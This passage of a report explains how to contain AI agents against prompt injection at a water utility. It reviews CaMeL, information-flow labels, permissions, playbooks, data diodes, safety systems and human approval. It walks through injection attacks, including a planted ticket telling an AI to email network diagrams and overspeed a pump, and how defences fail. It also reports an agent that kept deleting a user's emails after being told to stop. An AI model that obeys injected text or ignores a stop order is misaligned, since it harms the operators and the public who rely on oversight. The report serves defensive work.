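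*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which takes the separation further. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program before any model reads the tickets. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks each tool call against the operator's policies. This provides control-flow integrity, which means untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add an action the program doesn't contain.

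Control-flow integrity protects the choice of actions but not the values the agent puts into them. Dongol gives the example of an agent that reads a user's private notes and an outsider's email, has the quarantined model draft a reply, and sends it. An instruction in the email can make the model copy the notes into the reply, which the agent then sends as planned. CaMeL's policies can prevent this by blocking private data from going to anyone without permission to read it, but only if someone has written a suitable policy for the email tool.

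Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary a lot. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in an AgentDojo test but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent, a system that checks individual tool calls, each completed 59, although at least 20 attacks succeeded against Progent. SecureClaw's developers had little incentive to get the best out of CaMeL, and they had to adapt its software for the comparison. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe the reduction on the same benchmark as comparatively modest in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, but one of them also helped to develop CaMeL.

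Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, whose tasks are closer to a utility's work. Agents in this benchmark answer questions about industrial equipment such as chillers by consulting sensor records and known types of failure. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost 21.4. More capable models generally lost less, but Fable 5 was an exception, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model will keep the loss small.

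Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. In several runs, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested equipment or dates, so it returned data for something similar. The main agent's program could then use that data without detecting the substitution. This could be dangerous at a water utility even without an attacker, because vibration readings from the wrong pump might hide a failing bearing.

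Control-flow integrity can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator copied text from the database, including an instruction the researchers had planted there, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers blocked this attack by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels.

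In a test with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and never with the extra channel. But GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without any of these protections, so the attacks were not very demanding. The extra channel is valuable mainly because it would also stop better-written malicious instructions from taking the same route. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some ways untrusted data influences a program through its branches, so the current software may not always enforce the separation.

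The pattern is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches in advance for situations it might meet. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. When a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, the agents retained up to 57% of the performance of strong undefended ones. With one attempt, the corresponding figure was 28%. The single-attempt figure matters more for a control room, where a failed attempt could already have changed something.

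### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide what a program may do with it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by how much the agent may trust it and who may read it. In a simplified version with numbers, each value has a trust level i and a secrecy level c. Anything derived from several values gets the lowest of their trust levels, i = min(i₁, …, iₙ), and the highest of their secrecy levels, c = max(c₁, …, cₙ). A tool runs only if i is at least the tool's minimum and c is at most its maximum.

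If the utility gives engineers' notes a trust level of 2 and tickets a level of 1, a summary of both has level 1. A tool that changes pump settings and requires level 2 will reject that summary. No language model takes part in this decision, so an attacker cannot change it by writing persuasive text.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies such rules to the agent's complete plan before any tool runs. If a ticket determines which branch the agent takes, every action in that branch inherits the ticket's low trust level. Dongol points out that labels that follow data but ignore branches do not protect every plan. SPA also keeps the labels on stored data. In the paper's example, an invoice with an attacker's account number that the agent reads on Monday is still untrusted when the agent goes to pay it on Tuesday. A false ticket that a utility's agent saves in spring would likewise still be untrusted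 when the agent uses it in a summer heatwave.

In a simple agent, reading a single ticket can make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how quickly this reduces the agent's permitted actions. FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted results in variables, as in the dual-model pattern. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a variable and restrict the answer to a narrow format. An operator might accept a yes or no derived from a ticket as safe enough for some actions, because it cannot contain a new instruction.

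With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, its added components reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

Girrens and Wang found a much larger drop in task completion. Their plan-first agent, SPA, completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without labels and 29.0% with them, while successful attacks fell from four out of 949 to zero. Losing almost half of the completed tasks to stop four attacks doesn't seem worthwhile, although labels can also stop attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. SPA ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a better model might have planned around more of the restrictions.

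The label checks ended about 53% of the runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required more trusted input. Many legitimate tasks do this. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent has to use the account number on the invoice. A deployer can allow such cases by raising a value's trust level once it passes an explicit check, such as matching the account number to the supplier register. At the water utility, a pump number from a ticket could pass a check against the list of installed pumps. The claim that the pump's bearing is hot would need a temperature reading to support it.

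The protection depends on correct labels. If the utility marks all tickets from registered contractors as trusted, an attacker needs only a contractor's password. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) points out that untrusted text can also influence a model's decision without any of its words appearing in the output. The paper's tracker looks for such influence as well as copied content, and it detected the spread of untrusted data substantially better than FIDES in a test of 400 scenarios. An operator can avoid the need to detect such influence by treating everything a model writes after reading a ticket as untrusted, but this blocks more legitimate work.

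### Least privilege and checks on each action

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions that its job requires. An agent that inherits a user's login usually has far more. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on supercomputers, where an agent that analyses one project's data can often open files from all of its user's other projects. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the computer's access controls don't stop it from opening those files, because its user is allowed to open them.

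An agent therefore needs narrower permissions than the person it works for, and something other than the model must enforce them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a standard from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. The standard assigns permission decisions to application code or a policy engine. Progent enforces permissions with fixed rules about which tools an agent may call and what values it may pass to them.

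Microsoft uses a more elaborate version for agents that help to run its cloud network. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers of permission, which cover the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values passed to it, and the circumstances. For example, an agent might be allowed to read the details of at most ten devices, and only during an active incident, but not to change their configuration. The agent also acts on behalf of a named person, so it can do only what that person's permissions, its own permissions and the circumstances all allow. Any layer can block a call before it runs, and the check takes an average of 3.2 milliseconds.

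For the ticket summariser, such rules could allow it only to read tickets and write to one engineer's inbox. The version that proposes pump settings would also need a rule limiting the speeds it can propose for each pump to a numerical range.

How much legitimate work the rules block depends on how well they fit the job. Microsoft's system wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations, according to Malik and colleagues. Progent did much worse in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 60 varied shopping, programming and everyday tasks. Agents completed 3 to 25% of the tasks with it and 10 to 60% without it, depending on the model. The paper found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when an agent had many tools, and that its errors built up over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. A utility with one agent and a narrow job is probably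 closer to Microsoft's situation, where each team writes the rules for the tools it owns.

An operator can also monitor an agent and stop it when it exceeds its limits, but this gives weaker protection. AEGIS, a system built by Li, Niu and colleagues, watches which files, network addresses and tools an agent uses. In their tests, checking this activity against the agent's limits detected 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%. AEGIS reviewed the evidence once a second. That may be fast enough to interrupt the theft of a large dataset, but a single bad command could reach a pump before the monitor reacts.

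### Playbooks instead of free choice

In Microsoft's system, agents don't have permission to write to the core platform or the network devices. An agent that diagnoses a fault there selects a playbook, which is a fixed sequence of operations that people have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook then makes the change with its own limited permissions. Riskier changes need approval from several people, and agents cannot start the approval process.

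Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version. A model translates a user's request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results, so untrusted data can't get back to it. A maintenance agent that must read tickets or error logs to choose a playbook can't work this way, so an attacker may be able to influence its choice. Even then, the attacker can only make it choose from the fixed list.

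This makes the worst case much easier to calculate. Engineers can work out what would happen if the agent ran each playbook at the worst moment, on the wrong machine, or many times in a row. Restarting one server may be harmless, but restarting every server in a region would cause an outage. Each playbook therefore needs limits on how often it can run and how many machines it can affect, as well as a safe sequence of steps.

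Malik and colleagues report eight months of use, with more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks and 1,474 playbook runs. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra permissions and blocked them all, and it recorded no unauthorised writes. This is useful evidence that the rules held in ordinary operation. Agents regularly hallucinated capabilities and tried to use tools they didn't have, so the restrictions were needed even without an attacker. But Malik and colleagues don't describe a deliberate campaign to hijack the agents. The count of unauthorised writes would also miss an attack that persuaded an agent to run an authorised playbook for a bad reason.

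Agents limited to playbooks can't repair a fault nobody anticipated, so staff have to handle new problems or write new playbooks. Microsoft's arrangement has another drawback at night, because the person whose authority the agent uses must have an active session. Malik and colleagues say they have not fully solved the problem of one agent's output becoming another's input, the same weakness Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited.

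### One-way links out of the plant

Operators can remove an agent's network route to the equipment with a data diode, a device that sends data in only one direction, typically through an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant end and a receiver at the office end. Sensor readings pass through it into a copy of the plant's database on the business network, where the agent can analyse them. Because the office end has no transmitter, even an attacker who controls the whole business network, including the agent and its server, cannot send a command back through the link.

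Ordinary network software relies on the receiver to acknowledge each message, but a diode blocks these acknowledgments. Operators therefore install a program on each side that stands in for the computer on the other side. The sending side gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it may send important data more than once.

This guarantee comes from physics and does not depend on a model, a label or a policy, but it covers only one link. Plants still need software updates, new settings and sometimes remote help from suppliers, and each of these may require an inbound route such as a USB stick or a temporary connection. A utility that installs a diode but leaves a supplier's remote-access line open is still exposed to attackers who find that line.

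A diode doesn't interfere with the ticket summariser, and the agent that proposes settings can still work if an engineer enters the chosen values at a console inside the plant. The agent that changes settings itself can't work. Operators of cloud and payment systems can rarely use a diode for their main operations, because those systems exist to accept commands and transactions from outside. A diode also doesn't protect the data it sends out, so a hijacked agent could still pass the plant's sensor records to an outsider.

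### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

An interlock prevents an action unless a certain condition holds. For instance, it can stop a pump from starting while the valve that feeds it is closed. A safety instrumented system does a similar job for larger hazards, using its own sensors, controller and means of shutting down the process. If the pressure in a main exceeds a set limit, the safety controller cuts power to the pump motor, whether an engineer, a faulty program or a hijacked agent set the pump running too fast. Chemical plants and refineries commonly use full safety instrumented systems, whereas a small water utility may have only interlocks, relief valves and limits in its pump controllers.

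Engineers express the reliability of these systems as a probability of failure. The international standard IEC 61511 sets grades called safety integrity levels. At level 2, a function that the plant needs no more than about once a year may fail, on average, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the times it is needed.

An attacker could create many such occasions, but this helps less than it does against a language model, because many safety failures come from lasting hidden faults, such as a stuck relay. Suppose a relay has a 2% chance of sticking at some random time in a year and engineers test it annually. A fault lasts half a year on average before the test finds it, so the relay is out of order 1% of the time. An attacker who pushed the pressure over the limit every day would have about a 2% chance of succeeding that year. If a model failed independently in 1% of daily attacks,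 the attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can't change the safety system. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached its safety controllers and installed malware now known as Triton. The controllers detected a fault and shut down the plant, which led investigators to the malware. An agent should therefore have no connection to the safety controllers or to the computers that engineers use to program them. If the safety system shared sensors with the ordinary control system, one falsified reading could make both respond wrongly.

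Safety systems rarely stop an agent from completing its tasks, because they act only near dangerous limits. But an attacker who can't burst a main may instead cause disruption by triggering these systems repeatedly to shut down the pumps. Safety systems also cover only the hazards their designers considered. A pump that runs slightly too fast for a month may wear out early and waste electricity without reaching a trip limit.

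Computing, telephone and payment systems have partial equivalents. A cloud provider can limit each configuration change to one region until monitoring shows no problems, and a bank can cap the value of transfers per hour. But a safe state is harder to find for these systems. Stopping a pump for a while is usually safe, but shutting down a telephone network cuts off emergency calls.

### One ticket in a design with every limit

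Suppose the water utility combines all of these measures. Sensor readings leave the plant through a data diode, and the agent works on the business network. It has playbooks for scheduling an inspection and ordering a spare part, but none for changing a pump's speed. Such a playbook would need a connection into the plant, which would defeat the purpose of the diode, so an engineer enters all speed changes at a console there.

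An attacker then submits a ticket through a contractor's account. The ticket reports a hot bearing on pump 4, instructs any AI system reading it to email the network diagrams to an outside address, and recommends running pump 5 far above its normal speed to make up for losing pump 4. Assume the quarantined model does everything the attacker wants.

The quarantined model reads the email instruction but has no email tool to carry it out, and the planner never reads the ticket. But the quarantined model can still return the ticket's recommended speed for pump 5 in the field where the plan expects a speed. That value carries the ticket's low trust level, so the label check keeps it out of the agent's proposals. The engineer might still see it as a contractor's comment.

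If the utility had mislabelled contractors' tickets as trusted, the speed would pass that check, but the permission rules would reject it as outside pump 5's range. If that range were wrong too, the agent would still have no playbook for changing speeds. Even an attacker who took over the agent's server couldn't send the command through the diode. The speed could reach the pump only if the engineer accepted it and typed it in. Even then, the pump controller's own limit or the pressure trip should stop it.

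These layers are not fully independent. The labels, permissions and playbooks might all run on the same server, and the same small team might configure them, so one mistake or one stolen administrator password could defeat all three. It would not defeat the diode or the pressure trip, so they are worth having even if the software looks secure.

One part of the attack gets through every layer. The agent runs its playbook for scheduling an inspection, and the crew takes pump 4 out of service to look for a fault that doesn't exist. On most days this only wastes a morning, but if another pump is already out of service and demand is high, part of the district may lose pressure.

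### False data and permitted actions

None of these limits helps the agent determine whether pump 4's bearing is really hot. Wang and colleagues tested this weakness with attacks that work through the agent's legitimate use of what it reads. Some tried to make the agent call an unauthorised tool or abuse authority the user had given to a document. Execution-level defences, including Progent, reduced the success of these attacks to near zero. Other attacks changed a value the agent had to copy, invented a fact that determined which of two branches the agent took, or corrupted a calculation. Against these, Progent and another strong defence did little better than no defence.

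Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The explanation probably still applies. A permission check can establish that an agent is allowed to call a tool, but not that it has a good reason to.

Separation has the same weakness. Foerster and colleagues showed that false elements on a web page could make an agent follow a branch that the planner had written for a legitimate purpose. They tried to prevent this by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by having a second model check the first, but their attacks still got through. Making the second model stricter also made it flag more harmless pages.

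A utility can draw on better evidence than a web page provides. It can require a temperature reading from pump 4 before the agent schedules an urgent inspection, so an attacker would have to falsify the sensor reading as well as the ticket. It can also prevent the inspection playbook from taking a pump out of service when too few others are running. That rule would protect the district even if the ticket and the reading were both false, as long as the count of running pumps was correct.

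### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Some tasks can't fit into a fixed plan. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data contains. A request to complete the tasks due today on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent can't know what to do until it has read the list. The same is true of a maintenance ticket that refers to a supplier's bulletin for instructions on restarting a pump. To carry out those instructions, the agent has to base its actions on the bulletin's text, which separation prevents.

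Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 34 couldn't support such tasks. Popular benchmarks partly hide this limitation. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through, so they built AgentDyn, in which every task does. CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about software engineering, in which an agent repeatedly inspects results and revises its approach.

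The table shows how much the cost of containment varies with the task and the model.

| Limit | Test | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Industrial equipment, 112 tasks | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Industrial equipment, 112 tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
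| CaMeL | Industrial equipment, 112 tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Labels on a plan-first agent | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | Girrens and Wang |
| Progent | AgentDyn, 60 tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | Li, Wen and colleagues |
| Progent | AgentDyn, 60 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | Li, Wen and colleagues |
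| CaMeL | AgentDyn, 60 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | Li, Wen and colleagues |

CaMeL could still be useful at a utility despite its score of zero, since Li, Wen and colleagues chose only tasks that require the flexibility it gives up. A utility can use its own records to estimate roughly what share of its tasks a contained agent would complete. If a share d of the tasks depend on instructions in the data, and the agent can complete a share u of the others, it will complete about (1 − d)u of the total. With d at 30% and u at 80%, that is 56%.

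Engineers can reduce d by rewriting common supplier bulletins as playbooks, or by accepting bulletins only through a signed channel and treating them as trusted. A signed channel shifts the risk to the supplier, because anyone who can alter a bulletin before the supplier signs it can give instructions to the agent. The utility's staff can handle bulletins that are too rare or too complicated to justify either measure.

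## Human approval and falling back to manual control

Even with every limit in place, a dangerous speed setting can reach pump 5 if the shift engineer accepts the agent's proposal and types it in. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) calls this kind of approval the most common safeguard for agents. But in recent experiments, people approved between 24% and 86% of the harmful requests they saw, depending largely on what the screen showed them.

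### Before, during or after the action

People can approve an agent's action before it happens, supervise the agent as it works and interrupt it if necessary, or review its work afterwards. The right choice depends on how quickly the action takes effect and whether anyone can undo it.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Supervision: an engineer can watch a reservoir's level fall overnight and restart the pumps | Approval: an engineer decides before the agent orders a custom-built pump |
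| Fast | Review afterwards: a supervisor can correct a badly ordered inspection list the next morning | Approval if the action can wait; otherwise conventional controls, because nobody can call back a pressure surge |

Operators must be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails without confirming and continued after she told it to stop. A stop control should therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools, although this can't recall a command the agent has already sent. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) has a stop button that cancels the agent's current turn, but it doesn't interrupt an injection that the instrument has already taken over. Similarly, cutting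 off the utility's agent would leave a pump running at the last speed it received.

Reviewing an irreversible action after it happens can only help prevent the next one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks people about such an action after taking it is only notifying them. Reviewers also need records from outside the agent, because its own logs can look normal during an attack, as they do in the purchasing example from ASD's ACSC and its partners.

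### Automation bias and alarm overload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

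A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, but this might not make its users safer. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices monitor automation less carefully when it is highly reliable.

Automated aids can still improve average performance. In an experiment reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an aid responded correctly to 88.7% of events where the aid made no error, compared with 83.7% for people without one. But the aid caused people to miss events that it failed to flag. A utility might accept that tradeoff if the aid's errors were accidental, but an attacker can choose when the aid is wrong and what it recommends.

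Control rooms had related problems long before AI agents. In 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to a summary by the UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and there were so many alarms that operators responded less effectively. The regulator recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor, and instrumentation.co.za quotes its advice that "plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm". By the same reasoning, safety should not rely on an operator's response to an agent's request.

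### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many requests that they stop reading them closely. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, although some may have wanted a different plan. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

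Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked six more, a gain of less than one percentage point.

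A plant engineer might do better than these testers, who had none of their own work at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Even after Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, so it does not count as containment.

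People approve harmful requests even when they have few requests to review. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

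### Noticing a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. The 303 participants used agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or writing a medical report, then said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, and participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others. Just 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

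These participants weren't looking for attacks, and some of the effects were subtle, such as a poor cover letter. An engineer who knows the pump and expects attacks would probably notice more. More worryingly, one group received an interrupting alert whenever the agent's output was suspicious, and only 25% of them noticed anything unusual.

A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects the available tests didn't detect. The programmers missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are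 small, but a utility probably shouldn't count on last month's incident to keep its engineers alert.

### When the operator sees only the agent's account

Suppose the agent asks an engineer to approve running pump 5 faster because pump 4 has a hot bearing, and adds that the supervisor has agreed. A hijacked agent can write the same request. An engineer who has only this text is no better able than the agent to detect the injection, so the approval step delays the action without adding information.

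An approval request may also be accurate and still conceal the harm. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions make the agent copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

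In one test, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Those who saw the user's original instruction and a log recorded by a separate program approved 32.5%. When the screen also connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect, volunteers approved 24.2%, although this last improvement could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the most helpful screen.

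A log of the agent's actions still wouldn't show whether the bearing is hot. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors or their own senses. The engineer should read the sensors on the control-room display or at the pump, because a hijacked agent could misreport the readings. Comparing instruments that measure different things also helps. At Milford Haven, for example, a flow reading could in principle have contradicted the valve's indicated position.

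Independent evidence doesn't help if the engineer ignores it. The radiologists had the mammograms in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people agree with an AI system more often when they see its decision before forming their own. The utility could therefore show the engineer the readings and ask for a pump speed before revealing the agent's proposal. This takes longer, so it is practical only if there are few requests.

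### Two hundred requests in a shift

Suppose the agent sends the engineer 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes on average. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 67 minutes. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 16 seconds per request with the conventional prompt and approved more than half of the harmful ones. With better evidence, they took 33 to 39 seconds, and at that pace 200 requests would take about two hours. If the engineer spent three minutes checking instruments for each request, the checks would take ten hours, longer than the shift.

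The engineer's attention would probably also decline. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous request up to some capacity C. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching one is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C at 50, the chance falls to 20% by the 90th request. If a dangerous request is equally likely to be any of the 200, the engineer catches it about 48% of the time. With only 50 requests, the engineer always catches it. Turan assumed this curve rather than measuring it, and real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. But if people tire in roughly this way, sending them more requests can let more harm through.

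An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with C at 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions if the system sent 88% of them to the reviewer. If it sent only 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions. The utility could make this harder by limiting how many requests one contractor's tickets can generate.

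Suppose that 120 of the 200 requests are to read records, 50 are to make small reversible changes such as moving an inspection, ten are for something outside the agent's permitted limits, and 20 are proposed pump speeds. Software can allow the reads if the agent can't send the records to outsiders. It can apply fixed rules to the reversible changes, with a supervisor checking a sample the next day, and it can refuse the ten automatically. The engineer then has to review only the 20 proposals, which takes an hour at three minutes each. This requires managers to settle most cases in advance, whereas Yan's participants mostly chose "ask".

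The utility should also measure how well its engineers review the remaining requests. With three shifts a day, they would see about 21,900 a year. If one of these were malicious, engineers who approved everything would still be right 99.995% of the time, so a high accuracy rate would be very weak evidence of careful review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known-bad requests to the queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. The utility would need software to stop any test requests that engineers approved from reaching a pump.

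### When to switch the agent off

CISA and its partners recommend failsafes that return an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Claude Code similarly goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and Claude can't make progress. At a utility, this would leave the engineer to judge repeated requests from an agent that might be hijacked. It seems safer to cut the agent off and let the ordinary pump controllers take over.

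The threshold has to allow for legitimate actions being blocked by mistake. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a day and the permission rules wrongly block 0.3% of them, the rate that Malik and colleagues reported for Microsoft's system. That is an average of 0.6 a day. If the errors are independent, switching the agent off after one blocked action would interrupt it on about 45% of days, while switching it off after three in a day would interrupt it about once every six weeks. The lower threshold would catch some attacks sooner, but staff might get so used to false alarms that they switched the agent back on without investigating.

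Attacks that use only permitted actions would not trigger this threshold. The utility could also switch the agent off if it cites a reading that differs from the control-room display, if requests arrive faster than engineers can review them, or if engineers start missing too many test requests.

Once the agent is off, the controllers should return to a preset schedule, because holding the last speed they received could preserve the attacker's setting. The utility must also be able to switch to the schedule safely and often, since an attacker might trigger the threshold on purpose.

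### Running the plant without the agent

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. Much of their evidence comes from writing, programming and other office work, so it is hard to say how quickly a water engineer's skills would fade. But CISA and its partners warn that OT staff may lose the manual skills they need during an AI failure.

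Drills can preserve some of these skills, but a monthly drill shared among six crews gives each crew only two a year. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving some ordinary decisions for people as well. For instance, the utility might have engineers set pump speeds without the agent on one shift a week, rotating among the crews.

The utility's drills should cover both an agent that stops working and one that confidently recommends the wrong speed, because practising for the first may do little to prepare engineers for the second. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced missed alarms in training later overlooked fewer faults when the system failed to raise an alarm, but they were no less likely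 than the others to follow a false diagnosis.

Even skilled engineers can't replace the agent if there are too few of them. An engineer can do without the ticket summariser by reading thirty tickets. But if an agent makes 200 operating decisions per shift and each would take a person five minutes, replacing it would take nearly 17 hours of work, or about two extra engineers on an eight-hour shift. Conventional controllers could make some of these decisions if somebody has kept their schedules up to date.

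A cloud provider may make too many changes for staff to make by hand, however many it employs. It would need to keep its older automation working, or be able to freeze changes until engineers have checked the agent. A freeze may be safe for a few hours, but it becomes riskier as unfixed faults and delayed security updates accumulate.

A utility can find out whether it depends on the agent by switching the agent off for long enough to include a period of high demand, with extra staff on call. It should do this before cutting the jobs the agent was meant to replace, and repeat the test as equipment and staff change. If the utility fails the test, engineers who suspect a hijack will be reluctant to switch the agent off, however clear the written threshold for doing so is.

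## The arguments for waiting and for going ahead

A utility that has contained its agent and practised running without it still has to decide whether the remaining danger is a reason to wait. People for and against waiting mostly accept the same facts about prompt injection, but they disagree about how much harm an attacker can do with a rare failure, who should bear the risk, and what is lost by waiting.

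### Rare failures and deliberate attackers

People who favor waiting usually start by arguing that an attacker can search for the rare input that works, so a low success rate for single attacks, as reported by a vendor, is little reassurance. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes prompt injection as an architectural problem that a better system prompt can't remove, so a patient attacker will probably find an input that works.

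David C and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, but point out that the attacker must also get text in front of the agent, and that the hijacked agent must be able to do something harmful. Suppose a utility estimates that in a given year an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining a contractor's login, a 60% chance of then hijacking the agent, and a 5% chance of then finding a gap in the limits on pump speeds. The chance of a dangerous speed that year is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.3%, even though the model is easy to hijack.

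But if the attacker only wants the crew to take a healthy pump out of service, the agent already has permission to schedule the inspection. The attacker doesn't need to find a gap in the limits, so the chance of success is 6%, twenty times higher. The reply works for actions that the limits block, but the case for waiting still applies to harmful actions that they allow.

The 10% is also likely to rise. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks have increased markedly since September, according to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency says attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and at lower cost. A utility that relies on outsiders being unable to write tickets should assume that this protection is getting weaker.

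### One attack against many operators

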